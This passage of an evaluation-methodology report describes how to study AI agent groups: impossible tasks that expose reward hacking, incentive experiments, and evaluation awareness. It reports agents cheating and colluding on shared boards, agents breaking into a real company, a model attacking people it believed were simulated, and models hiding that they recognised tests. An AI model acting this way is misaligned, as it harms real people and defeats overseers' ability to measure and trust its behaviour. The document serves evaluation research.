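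If the evaluator deliberately includes impossible tasks, any pass on one must be a hack or a scoring error, and no one has to read the agent's reasoning to detect it. It is best to pair each impossible task with a solvable one that is otherwise identical. The evaluator can then use the pairs to roughly correct the score for cheating. Let s be the share of solvable tasks that agents solve honestly, and h the share of impossible tasks that they "pass". If agents cheat only after failing to solve a task honestly, and cheating succeeds equally often on both kinds of task, their pass rate on solvable tasks is s + (1 − s)h. For example, if agents pass 60% of the solvable tasks and 20% of the impossible ones, s is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 50%.

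The evaluator can also vary how many agents in each group have impossible tasks. If agents start organising only when most of the tasks are impossible, that would support the view that they want to pass. If they organise just as readily when nearly all of them can succeed honestly, a habit of teamwork becomes more plausible.

Agents also need an honest alternative to cheating when a task is impossible. The evaluator could tell them at the start that reporting a task as impossible counts as a success if the report is correct and a failure if it isn't. This would measure honesty and also help distinguish reward hacking from reciprocal cooperation. Suppose the evaluator confirms a correct report immediately but lets the agent keep running. The agent's own score is now safe, so if it stays to help others cheat, it can't be doing so to get its own pass.

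Evaluators should record what agents believe about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those beliefs afterwards. An evaluator could instead copy a running agent at regular intervals and ask the copy what the scorer checks, how likely the agent is to pass, and how much the other agents would gain from its help. Deleting the copy after questioning keeps the questions from influencing the original.

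An agent's answers about its beliefs won't always match what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Evaluators should therefore change agents' beliefs as well as ask about them, for example by telling half the groups that nobody will check how they got their answers.

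Each comparison should change one incentive from the earlier predictions, such as whether partners will meet again or whether a recruiter is present. The evaluator should assign the change to whole groups, because agents that receive it could influence those that don't. This takes many runs. Suppose ten groups of 50 agents get a shared bonus and ten don't, and behaviour within each group has a correlation of 0.2. If half the agents would help without the bonus, it would have to change that share by about 30 percentage points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 1,000 independent runs, a change of 9 points would be enough.

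Using 200 groups of five reduces the detectable change to about 12 points, if the correlation stays the same. But a group of five may never develop the coordinators and recruiters that mattered in July. A sensible compromise is to use many small groups to test individual motives and a few large ones to look for behaviour that appears only in large groups.

Comparing isolated with connected runs measures the total effect of contact, but it doesn't separate the effects of getting information, seeing others cheat, receiving requests and having chances to help. An intermediate condition would give isolated agents a read-only copy of an old board. If they cheat more than fully isolated agents, the increase must come from the information or the example, since nobody is there to make requests or return favours. A further increase in cheating on a live board would suggest that interaction also contributes.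 In every condition, the instructions should state whether agents may cooperate, or the evaluator won't be able to tell teamwork from collusion.

### When agents suspect a test

Agents may behave differently in all of these conditions if they think they are being tested. Researchers call this belief evaluation awareness, and AISI published findings on it in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

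The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the question, regardless of what it concluded or whether the answer affected its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure the effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the other safety results.

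The absence of remarks about being tested doesn't show that agents are unaware of the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

The main danger in group evaluations is misreading why agents help each other, since a reward-seeking agent may help its peers only to get a good score from the grader. One agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also spread to all the others through the shared message board, so 50 agents can seem to have decided independently to behave well when they are all acting on the same agent's guess.

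But agents' awareness that they are being tested is no reason to dismiss bad behaviour. The July agents knew they were taking a test, and they broke into a real company anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They recommend counting harmful acts as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it believes the situation is a simulation.

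One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool for this that simulates the settings in which companies deploy models. Evaluators can also measure the effect of suspicion directly by posting an early message on a random half of the boards, saying that the exercise is a test of how agents treat one another. If the message makes agents much more generous or honest, behaviour on the other boards is a poor guide to what agents would do in ordinary use, because many agents on those boards probably had the same suspicion to some degree. If the message changes nothing, either suspicion has little effect or agents on every board already had it, and evaluators would need a more realistic test to find out which.
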